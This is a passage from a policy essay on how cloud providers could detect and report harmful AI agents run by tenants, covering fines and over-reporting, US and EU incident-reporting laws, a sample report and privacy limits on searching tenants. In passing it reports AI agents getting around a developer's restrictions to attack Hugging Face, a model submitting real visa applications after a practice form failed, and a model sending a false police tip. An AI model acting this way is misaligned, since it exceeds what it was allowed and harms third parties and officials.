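The same reasoning can apply to a cloud provider. Suppose a provider gets 10,000 alerts a year about its tenants. Of the 100 strong alerts, 50 are right (50 per cent), as are 45 of the 900 moderate ones (5 per cent) and 9 of the 9,000 weak ones (0.1 per cent), so 104 tenants are harmful. A report costs the provider $50, and half of all unreported harm is later discovered. The provider will report the strong alerts if the fine for not reporting is above $200, the moderate ones if it is above $2,000 and the weak ones if it is above $100,000. The government can investigate 100 reports and picks them at random because they all look alike.

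| Fine | Reports | Reports that are right | Harmful tenants found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | None | None |
| $1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | About 10 |
| $1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | About 1 |

Under the highest fine, the provider reports all 104 harmful tenants to the government, but investigators find only about one of them. The provider also has no reason to pay staff to separate strong alerts from weak ones, since it will report them all.

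Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, with a $10,000 fine, a $450 fee would raise the cost of a report to $500. The provider would still report the strong alerts, because not reporting one would cost it $2,500 on average, but not the moderate ones, where that figure is $250. The fee lets the government keep the fine large enough to make monitoring worthwhile without receiving a report on every alert.

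The American record that Takáts examined fits his model. Fines and reports increased in the years after the September 2001 attacks, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things also changed in those years, so this doesn't prove that over-reporting caused the fall in prosecutions. Fines have since grown far beyond the Bank of Boston's $500,000. TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay about $3 billion for failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored.

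A recipient could partly solve the problem by asking providers to rank their reports by urgency, but providers would soon mark everything urgent if the government also fined them for ranking a serious case too low. There is a better remedy for cloud providers than for banks, because the evidence behind a good complaint is easier to check afterwards. An auditor can check whether the complaint matches the provider's connection records. The government could then fine a provider for ignoring a complaint that its records confirmed, but not for wrongly dismissing a vague alarm. This would give the provider much less reason to report weak suspicions just in case.

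### Who must report an AI incident

US states have written the most specific AI reporting laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares their deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a 72-hour deadline and take effect at the start of 2027. In California, reports go to the state's emergency services office, which also accepts them from the public, so a cloud provider may file one but doesn't have to.

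Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

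Arnold and Llerena doubted that the July attack on Hugging Face qualified as a reportable incident. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public reports in July did not establish that they had tried to deceive the company. Nobody was hurt, and it was hard to connect a limited theft of data with a catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials also said the incident fell below the state's threshold. Even a developer that had to report could send little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require a developer to settle disputed questions before it reports, even though a report is meant to help answer them.

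The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code for these developers sets specific deadlines, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

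In October 2026 the White House made a much broader demand. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An Anthropic model also sent a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and reported the visa applications to the State Department on 8 October.

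The next day the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The full statement, published in Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, calls the process "not optional" and says the task force will not tolerate delayed notification. It doesn't define an incident or name a statute that creates the duty and, as Curi and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain how the government would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to notify the government. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory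 liability for companies that report critical incidents, which would give them some of the protection banks have.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Mostly incidents that caused injury or worse | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same definition | 72 hours | Takes effect in 2027 |
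| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | The same definition | 72 hours | Takes effect in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force, with an investigation of OpenAI under way |
| White House demand | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | A demand with no stated penalty |

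*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that oversees the testing of advanced models and can block dangerous ones.

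The SAFE AI Act would require incident reports from "frontier labs", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, would have required them from any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power for training, whatever its revenue, according to Hashim and colleagues' *Congress moves at tech pace*. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe no duty in any of the three bills for a cloud provider to report what its tenants' agents do.

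### Modal's position under these rules

Little of this applies to a host such as Modal, whose customer's program OpenAI's agents took over in July. Modal did not train the models, so the state laws, the EU's AI Act and the White House's demand would not have covered it, even if all of them had been in force. Its own platform was not compromised, which rules out most duties to report security incidents. There was no child abuse material and no apparent threat to anyone's life. If Modal had noticed the agents on 9 July, it could have kept quiet without breaking any of the reporting rules described here.

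A large company may be both a host and a developer. If a Google Cloud tenant's agent did damage while running on Google's Gemini model, the White House's phrase "incidents involving their models" could require Google to report it, but only as Gemini's developer. If the agent ran on another company's open-weight model instead, Google would not have to report the same damage done from the same machine.

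Threats to life are the main exception. If a European cloud provider learned that a tenant's agent was attacking a hospital's patient systems, it would probably have to tell the police under the Digital Services Act. The rule applies whether a person or an agent is responsible, and regardless of who trained the model. It would not apply to the shipping line's losses, because they are only financial.

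Open-weight models leave the largest gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should extend to open models and AI agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would be monitoring such a worm, and the AI laws would not require a host that noticed its connections to report them.

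Several proposals would widen developers' duties. GovAI, a research organisation, wants developers to report near misses and incidents during testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to explain in writing why their systems are not a danger to national security, and to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering anything that weakens that argument. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft had already dropped the states' requirement of actual harm.

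A broad trigger is reasonable for developers because there are so few. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would contain about five companies, so a small office could read all their near-miss reports. Applying the same trigger to cloud providers would recreate the banks' problem, because a provider with a million tenants might have thousands of near misses a week, most of them false alarms or a tenant's own mistakes.

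### A report from metadata alone

A report about an agent can be useful without containing anything the tenant stored or computed. The invented example below concerns the school district whose server an outsider's agent has taken over. It uses only a victim's complaint, account details, connection records and requests to the provider's control systems.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of report | 14 March, 06:40 UTC |
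| What prompted it | A complaint from a logistics company at 04:55, which staff matched to connection records at 05:20 |
| What the machine did | Contacted 6,300 outside addresses between 02:10 and 05:31, 212 of them more than a hundred times |
| Signs of an AI agent | About 600 exchanges with a model developer's servers in that time, roughly one every 20 seconds, and none in the previous 90 days |
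| Account | A school district, customer since 2021, with a contact whom staff have reached by phone |
| Who seems to be in control | Probably an outsider: someone created a new access key at 02:04 from an address the district had never used |
| What the provider did | Blocked new outgoing connections at 05:31 and sealed an unread copy of the disk; the district's website still works |
| Who knows | The district since 05:50, the complainant since 06:10 |
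| What the provider does not know | The agent's instructions, its operator, the account that pays for the model, and whether any intrusion succeeded |
| Confidence | High that an attack took place; moderate that an agent carried it out |

This couldn't include most of what Arnold and Llerena want to know after an incident, such as what prompts the agent had and which safeguards its developer had turned off. Only the operator or the model developer would know that. But it does show when the attack began, when somebody noticed, what stopped it, and which records exist for the next investigator.

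The last two entries matter as much as the rest. Police officers who received the child abuse reports often couldn't judge how seriously to take them. If the provider separates what it saw from what it infers, a reader can act on the attack without accepting that an agent was behind it. The provider should also be able to send the form before filling in every field. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice during an incident and a full report later, much as NIS2 already requires.

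### Choosing the recipient

No single recipient could do everything that needs doing with this report.

| Recipient | What it could do | What it would lack | When telling it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant or operator | Stop the agent, repair the damage, explain what the agent was for | Sometimes the staff or skill to act | When the tenant is the suspect |
| Model developer | Match the times to an account, read the prompts, refuse further requests | Control of the machine | When the tenant's privacy outweighs the benefit |
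| Victim | Close the way in, check for losses, preserve evidence | The power to stop the agent elsewhere | When there are thousands of possible victims and little evidence |
| Government | Compel others to give evidence, order secrecy, connect reports from several providers | Speed, and often staff | When the problem is an honest tenant's minor fault |

The provider should usually tell the tenant first, because the tenant can act at once and telling a customer about its own account raises few privacy problems. For the dental clinics whose agent is deleting X-rays, nobody else needs to know. A law that copied the banks' secrecy rule would let the provider ask the clinics about the deletions, as a bank can ask about an odd payment, but forbid it to say that it had reported them. Such secrecy makes sense for the fraudster but not for the clinics, so a law could require it only when the provider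 suspects the tenant of a crime or an investigator asks for it.

Existing laws overlook the model developer as a recipient of reports. With the school district's report, the developer could look for an account that made about 600 requests from one address between 02:10 and 05:31. It could then read the prompts, refuse further requests and perhaps identify the operator. Hugging Face could not have known to send OpenAI such a report on 13 July, because it did not know whose model was responsible. A cloud provider might be able to tell whose model a machine is using from the addresses the machine contacts.

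The provider could limit the loss of privacy by sending the developer only the network address and the times, without the tenant's name. If the agent ran an open-weight model on the rented machine, there would be no developer to tell.

Victims need different amounts of information. The logistics company that complained should learn that the provider has blocked the machine. The provider might also warn the owners of the 212 addresses that the machine contacted more than a hundred times, but warning the owners of all 6,300 would mostly mean sending vague notices to people the machine had contacted once. Notices with little detail did almost nothing for infected websites in Vasek and Moore's experiment.

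Reports also need to go to the right place. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI emailed a general public inbox a month after discovering that its agent had breached the Australian Medicare portal. They also report that Google waited nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A 72-hour deadline would have eliminated most of those delays, but the state laws wouldn't have imposed one because neither incident clearly met their definition.

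Reports filed on those deadlines would come too late to stop an agent. At three actions a minute, the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an agent takes about 4,300 actions in 24 hours, 13,000 in 72 hours and 65,000 in California's 15 days. The provider therefore has to call the tenant, and where appropriate the victim and the model developer, as soon as its records confirm the harm. The report to the government can follow a day or more later, because its main uses are investigating and linking cases.

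The government should get far fewer reports than the other recipients. One possible trigger is that the provider has confirmed an attack on outsiders and has restricted or suspended a machine because of it. This trigger requires no search, and an auditor can verify it from the provider's own records. If a detector raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, as in the earlier example, reporting only after confirmation would send the government about 99 cases instead of 1,099, provided that staff judged every alarm correctly. A second trigger would have to cover providers that ignore confirmed harm, because otherwise a provider could avoid reporting by never suspending anyone. For example, the duty could begin when a complaint matches the provider's records, whatever the provider then does.

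An official recipient also has to be able to act on reports and pass them on. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting how agencies share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, which could leave a warning with a state office that has no power to respond. The recipient's independence matters too, because tenants might reasonably worry about a political office holding reports on who rents which machines. The federal centre that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Congress could reduce the risk by naming an agency with a narrow purpose, limiting what it may do with the reports and requiring it to delete those that lead to no further action.

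Reports about individual tenants should stay confidential, but each provider could publish yearly totals showing how many harmful machines it had confirmed, how often it noticed them before a victim complained, how long it took to act, and how many tenants it had suspended by mistake. These figures would give legislators their first good evidence of how often cloud providers catch misbehaving agents.

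## Privacy law and the limits on searching tenants' activity

A provider that waits for complaints can leave most of its tenants' activity unexamined. It has to examine more to catch a harmful agent earlier, and privacy law limits how much a government can require it to examine. Providers are fairly free to study their own billing and network records. But an order to search tenants' files would face constitutional objections in the United States and fundamental-rights objections in Europe, and an American court might then refuse to admit evidence from the search.

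### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If they search without one, a court can exclude what they found and any later evidence it led to.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private companies. In a 1984 case, FedEx employees opened a package, found white powder and called federal agents, who looked inside again without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this second look was not a search, because the agents were virtually certain to find nothing important that the employees hadn't already seen. Lawyers call this the private search doctrine.

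A company that searches on the government's behalf loses that freedom. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examined how this would affect cloud providers required to report on their customers' AI training. The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company is acting for the government, so appeals courts use several. Some courts consider whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company mainly wanted to help the government. Others consider whether the government compelled the search or took part in it.

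Suppose Congress ordered cloud providers to scan every tenant's disk for harmful agents. The fraudster who writes to pensioners might then benefit:

1. The provider scans his disk because the law requires it, and finds the letters.
2. It reports him to the police, who charge him.
3. His lawyer argues that the provider was acting for the government, which had no warrant and no prior reason to suspect him.
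4. If the judge agrees and no exception applies, prosecutors lose the letters and whatever the letters led them to.

The government's best reply is a 1989 Supreme Court case about federal rules that required railway companies to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents. The Court treated the tests as government searches, even though private companies carried them out, but allowed them without warrants because their purpose was safety, not ordinary law enforcement. Congress could likewise require scans solely to protect networks and bar prosecutors from using the results, which would let providers stop misbehaving agents but would not help convict anyone. Even then, courts would probably not extend the railway ruling to a million tenants' files, because railway crews worked in a closely regulated industry and the tests followed particular events.

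### Automated flags that no employee checked

American providers must report child sexual abuse material but need not search for it, and courts have given that distinction a lot of weight. Google searches voluntarily. Its staff view a known image or video once and store its hash, a fingerprint-like string of characters that software computes from the file. Software then compares customers' files with the stored hashes.

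In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not acting for the government, because no law compelled it to compare hashes. A year later, in *United States v. Bebris*, the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for its searches. Cloud providers could similarly argue that they have a business reason to look for attacks from their machines, because such attacks can get their IP addresses blocklisted and drive away customers.

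The law is less clear on what the police may open after a report. In 2016 the Tenth Circuit considered an email that AOL, an internet company, had stopped before delivery. Courthouse News reported that AOL's software had flagged one attachment, but its staff had not viewed any of the files. NCMEC then opened the email and all four attachments. The court held that NCMEC counted as part of the government and had searched further than AOL. But in a second appeal, *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the Tenth Circuit let the evidence against the sender, Walter Ackerman, stand because NCMEC had acted in good faith.

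Courts still disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that exactly match a known hash. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit let a detective open them without one, because the match was so reliable that he learned nothing new. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant, because nobody at Google had looked at the defendant's own files. The Fourth Circuit joined the Ninth in March 2026, comparing files in Google Drive to papers in a filing cabinet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026). In July the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Sixth. The legal blog post *CA11* quotes its view that Google's computer had merely saved one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded.

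Flags about agents would be much weaker than an exact match. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's software flagged videos using a method that also catches altered copies and partial matches. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and they left the question open. A detector that uses traffic patterns to infer that an agent is probably attacking someone is even further from virtual certainty, especially if only 9 per cent of its alarms are right.

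Police who receive a copy of a flagged tenant's disk should therefore get a warrant before opening it, which need not be very difficult. In Ackerman's case, Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that police would "struggle not at all to obtain warrants" on such facts, and a victim's complaint that matches the provider's connection records would also be good evidence. The provider can block the attack while the police wait for the warrant.

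A provider could also have an employee examine the files before reporting them, as Google did in a case that Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026) summarises. Police could then repeat the employee's examination with less legal risk. But Lu warns that the provider needs its own business reasons for the review. If it reads tenants' files mainly to help the police, it starts to look like their agent.

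### Usage figures and content

Lu distinguishes content from objective usage data, which includes how much processing power a customer used, for how long, and the customer's name, payment details and network addresses. Providers already collect this data for their own business, so she thinks the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect it. She thinks the amendment does protect what a tenant stores, particularly if the tenant uses confidential computing to shut the provider out or encrypts the files, which on this view is like locking a briefcase.

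She makes a similar distinction in her First Amendment argument. The amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as restrict their speech, but courts are lenient about commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The dates and size of a training run would probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a customer's model could help hackers might not, in which case a law requiring that opinion would face a stricter test.

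The invented report on the school district's server contains both facts and judgements. The provider's records show that the machine contacted 6,300 addresses, but the provider made a judgement in reporting that an outsider was probably in control and that it was moderately confident an agent was involved. Under Lu's reasoning, those judgements would be the entries most open to challenge. However, banks have long had to explain to the government why a payment looks suspicious, and a confidential report to an investigator does not force the provider to say anything publicly. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by requiring the facts and making the judgements optional.

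Lu accepts a drawback of her approach, which is that the figures easiest to collect may reveal little about danger. This is a serious problem for rules based on chip-hours, which would miss the furniture importer. It matters less for tracing an agent after a complaint, because tracing depends mainly on connection records, which are closer to Lu's usage figures than to content.

### What tenants give up by using a cloud

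One reply to Lu is that tenants have already handed their data to someone else. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave almost everything in the cloud unprotected.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since retreated from that reading. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. The Court held in June that obtaining Okello Chatrie's data was a search, even though he had chosen to let Google store it, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate. Kerr (2026) had supported the government on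 the location records in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, but even he accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers". A tenant's disk is much more like such a locker than like a list of dialled numbers.

*Chatrie*, decided after Lu's article, strengthens her point about content but makes her point about metadata less certain. The older rule probably still covers a server's connections, because they don't track a person's movements. But a tenant's log-in addresses could reveal roughly where someone was each day, so a court might now require a warrant for months of them.

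Banks have to monitor their customers because the law holds them to a "reason to suspect" standard. Congress could probably apply the same standard to a cloud provider's billing records, which resemble a bank's records. But applying it to tenants' files would amount to ordering the provider to search them.

How investigators frame a request also matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes searches that start with a clue and look through everybody's data for a suspect. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit compared one such search, of 592 million Google accounts, to the open-ended rummaging that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. In 2023 Colorado's highest court found a warrant to search Google users' queries specific enough, because its narrow search terms limited the intrusion. But the court assumed, without deciding, that the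 warrant lacked probable cause against any particular person, and it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. If police asked a cloud provider to name every tenant whose machine had contacted a certain website last month, that would be the same sort of request. The shipping line's complaint is legally safer because it gives one address and one time, and so points to one tenant.

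Another reply is that tenants agreed to searches when they accepted the terms of service. Some courts have accepted this, and Lu cites a 2020 ruling that a man had consented to Microsoft's scan of his OneDrive folders by accepting its terms. Other courts have compared such terms to a lease, under which a landlord may enter a flat for repairs but the renter keeps the right to privacy from the police. Lu found no clear notice in the AWS, Microsoft or Google Cloud terms that the company would monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

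The Supreme Court may decide whether a company's right to review and disclose files also lets the government search them without a warrant. Adam Blocker lost on this issue in the Seventh Circuit in May 2026, and Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) asked the justices to decide it in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Even if Blocker loses again, a law that forced every provider to put such a right in its contracts would be harder to defend, because tenants who cannot choose a provider without that clause have hardly consented freely.

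### Orders to break encryption

Confidential computing would defeat an order to scan tenants' memory unless the provider built a backdoor. Lu argues that ordering a provider to write one would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s, and she thinks the code that protects tenants' data also expresses the provider's public commitment to privacy. Writing a backdoor would force the provider to contradict that commitment. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Lu thinks the government would fail, because the order would affect all tenants to catch a few, and those few could add their own encryption.

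No court has settled the question. It arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security on a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court made a final ruling.

The main argument against treating an order to write a decryption tool as compelled speech is that the tool performs a function and expresses no opinion. Nobody reads it, and customers who knew the law required it would not take it for the provider's own view. Since 1994, Congress has also required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. If every order to write code were compelled speech, that law and many software safety rules would be in doubt. Yet even the 1994 law requires a telephone company to decrypt a call only if the company supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

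The free-speech claim is therefore the weaker half of Lu's argument. Her practical objections hold however the courts rule on speech. A backdoor would put honest tenants' medical and financial records at risk, and a careful criminal could avoid it.

### What an American provider may disclose unasked

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose, and to whom, even when they discovered the information lawfully. To compel disclosure, the government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data. The Act's rules on voluntary disclosure are less well known but matter more for reports about agents.

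| What the provider has | To a victim, model developer or other company | To a government office |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata about a tenant | The Act allows it | Only under an exception, such as consent, an emergency or protecting the provider's own rights or property |
| A tenant's content | Only under an exception, such as consent or protecting the provider's own rights or property | Under those exceptions, in an emergency, or if the provider found it inadvertently and it seems to concern a crime |

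The Act would let the provider give the importer's name to the shipping line, though the provider's contract might not. The provider could not volunteer the name to the police unless an exception applied. The emergency exception requires danger of death or serious physical injury, so an attack on a hospital might qualify but altered cargo bookings would not. The exception for protecting the provider's property might cover a hijacked machine, but it fits less well when the only victim is a third party.

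The exception for content found inadvertently would cover an engineer who came across stolen passwords while repairing a disk, but probably not a provider whose detector had been looking for them.

If Congress wanted providers to report agents to a government office, it would therefore have to amend the Act or write a clear exception into the new law, as it did for reports to NCMEC. Preserving evidence is easier under current law. A provider can keep its own records, and if the government asks, it must preserve them for 90 days while investigators seek the proper order. The government can extend that period once.

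### The expiring law on sharing threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 fills part of this gap. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It applies despite other laws, so a provider can give the government an attacking machine's address and the times of the attack. Sharing is voluntary, but the provider must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

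The law would fit the school district's server, because an intruder was using it to attack other networks. Whether it would cover the fraudster's letters is less clear, since they deceive people without necessarily attacking a computer. It would probably not cover the dental clinics' agent, which had permission to delete files.

The legal protections for sharing cyber threat information expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only in temporary spending laws. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that the latest extension ran until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted protection until 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also stop officials from pressing social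 media companies to restrict speech.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He also said the law's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, though an update would help. A legal duty to report agents would be easier to build on a permanent version of this law than on one that can lapse every few months.

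### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to information about identifiable people, which can include a network address if the company holding it has a lawful way to find out whose it is. A company needs a legal basis to use such information. Keeping networks secure can be one, so a provider may watch for attacks as long as it collects no more than it needs.

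Tenants' files are different because a provider normally handles the personal data in them only on the tenant's instructions. If it reads the dental clinics' patient records for its own purposes, it takes on full responsibility for that use and needs its own legal basis. The Regulation also restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, which would complicate a shared list of suspected fraudsters. It gives individuals some protection against purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. If a program shut down a sole trader's machine, the trader could often insist that a person review the decision.

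A law could supply the missing legal basis, but it would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2011 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected a Belgian music society's request that an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for piracy, permanently and at its own expense. The court said such a filter would burden the provider's business, process every customer's data and perhaps block lawful material. In 2012 it ruled the same way in a case about a company that hosted users' files.

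The court has accepted narrower searches. In 2019 it allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found unlawful, and posts with essentially the same message, provided that Facebook didn't have to judge each one itself. An order to look for exact copies of a known malicious program would resemble that, but looking for agents that seem to be misbehaving would require the kind of judgement the court wanted to avoid.

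### How long Europe lets providers keep records

The court has also limited duties to keep records, even records that nobody opens. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies store data about everyone's communications for six months to two years. It reasoned that such records reveal much about people's lives and that storing them could make people feel constantly watched. In 2020 it confirmed that a country could not impose a general duty of this kind on hosting companies either.

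But the 2020 ruling allowed some exceptions. Countries may require companies to keep customers' identities and, to fight serious crime, the network addresses from which people connect, though the addresses only for a limited time. They may order a company to preserve existing data quickly once there is something to investigate. They may require general retention of traffic data only during a serious threat to national security, with a time limit and independent review. In 2024 the court also allowed general retention of network addresses for investigating lesser offences, if companies store them in a way that prevents anyone from building a picture of a person's private life.

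This suggests that a European law could probably make cloud providers record which tenant held which address and when, which is what the shipping line needs, but a law that made them store for a year every address that every tenant's machine contacted would probably fail. Providers could still keep some of that information briefly for their own security, and a complaint could lead to an order to preserve it.

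Keeping records for a few weeks would have been enough in the July incident, when Hugging Face shut the agents out four days after the agents had taken over the program at Modal, but not in the Australian Medicare breach, which the government learned of three months later. Prompt notice is more valuable when records are kept only briefly, because a victim who complains late may find none left to preserve.

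### Sorting the signals

A duty that had to be lawful in both places could sort the signals roughly as follows. American law lets providers do more than this voluntarily, and contracts can widen or narrow what they may do.

| Signal | What the provider needs before using it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment, hours and size of machine | Nothing more than its ordinary business reasons | It needs them to bill the tenant |
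| Which tenant held which address, and when | Nothing more | Without this it cannot match a complaint to a tenant |
| Requests to its control systems, traffic volumes and recent connections | Nothing more, if it keeps them briefly for security | They reveal less than files, but can add up to a detailed picture |
| One tenant's connections in detail over several weeks | A specific reason, such as a complaint that matches its records | Long records can reveal business partners and private habits |
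| A sealed copy of one tenant's disk | A specific reason | Evidence may vanish, and nobody has to read the copy yet |
| Prompts sent to a model it hosts | A specific reason, or clear contract terms | Prompts are content, though the host has to process them |
| A tenant's files or memory, for the police | A court order or the tenant's consent | These are the tenant's private papers |
| Every tenant who contacted a given address, for the police | A narrow court order | Most of the people it identifies will be innocent |

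A provider can take most of the steps for handling a complaint without a court order. It needs one only when someone outside the company wants to read the sealed copy of the disk.

### Foreign tenants and trade secrets

American constitutional protection is weaker for foreigners. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Courts haven't fully settled how this ruling applies to a foreigner's files on an American server, but Congress would take less constitutional risk by ordering searches of foreign tenants alone. Such a law would miss American fraudsters, as well as foreign AI agents that had taken over an American school's server.

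A duty to search tenants' activity would also cause legal conflicts in Europe. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A 2018 American law requires providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad, while the EU's data protection rules restrict compliance with foreign orders not based on an international agreement. A provider with a German tenant could face an American order to search and a European ban on obeying it. A duty limited to addresses, times and confirmed attacks would cause fewer such conflicts, though even those can be personal data.

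Companies also have secrets that data protection law doesn't cover. A tenant's disk may hold a trading strategy, an unreleased AI model or the formula for a drug. Metadata can also reveal secrets. A sudden rise in chip use may show that a company is training a new model, and regular connections to a rival may suggest a merger. Reports to a government office would therefore need protection from public records requests, and provider staff who investigate alarms should not share what they see with colleagues who sell competing products.

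The fear of being watched can deter people from lawful activity. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. A newspaper might similarly avoid using an agent to sort leaked documents if it thought its provider was scanning the files. Legislators would find this effect hard to measure, because the newspaper would not announce that it had decided not to pursue a story.

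### Checks that answer only yes or no

Lu suggests technology that would show a regulator only whether a customer is complying. American law gives some support to such narrow checks. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's inspection of a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. Comparing files' hashes with those of known abuse images is nearly as narrow.

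Agents don't fit the comparison as well, since running one is legal. A check that revealed only whether a tenant had an agent would expose lawful activity without showing whether the agent was doing harm. Even a known hacking program may belong to a security company that has its clients' permission to use it. An exact hash match is also easy to avoid, because changing a single character in the program changes its hash. Looser matching would catch more copies but would lose the certainty that courts have relied on.

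Yes-or-no answers are more promising for questions about one event. The shipping line could ask the provider whether the machine at a certain address had contacted its system at 02:14. A "yes" would confirm the complaint without naming the importer, and the provider could withhold the name until a court ordered its release or the importer agreed to it. Two providers could also use a cryptographic method to compare their lists of customers suspended for confirmed attacks. Each would learn only which names appeared on both lists.

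A series of yes-or-no answers can still identify a tenant. Each well-chosen question can halve the number of tenants who fit, so 20 questions are enough to single out one tenant in a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). A law that relied on such checks would have to limit who could ask, and require a reason for each question and a record of the questions for an auditor.

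## Competition, cost and where the business would go

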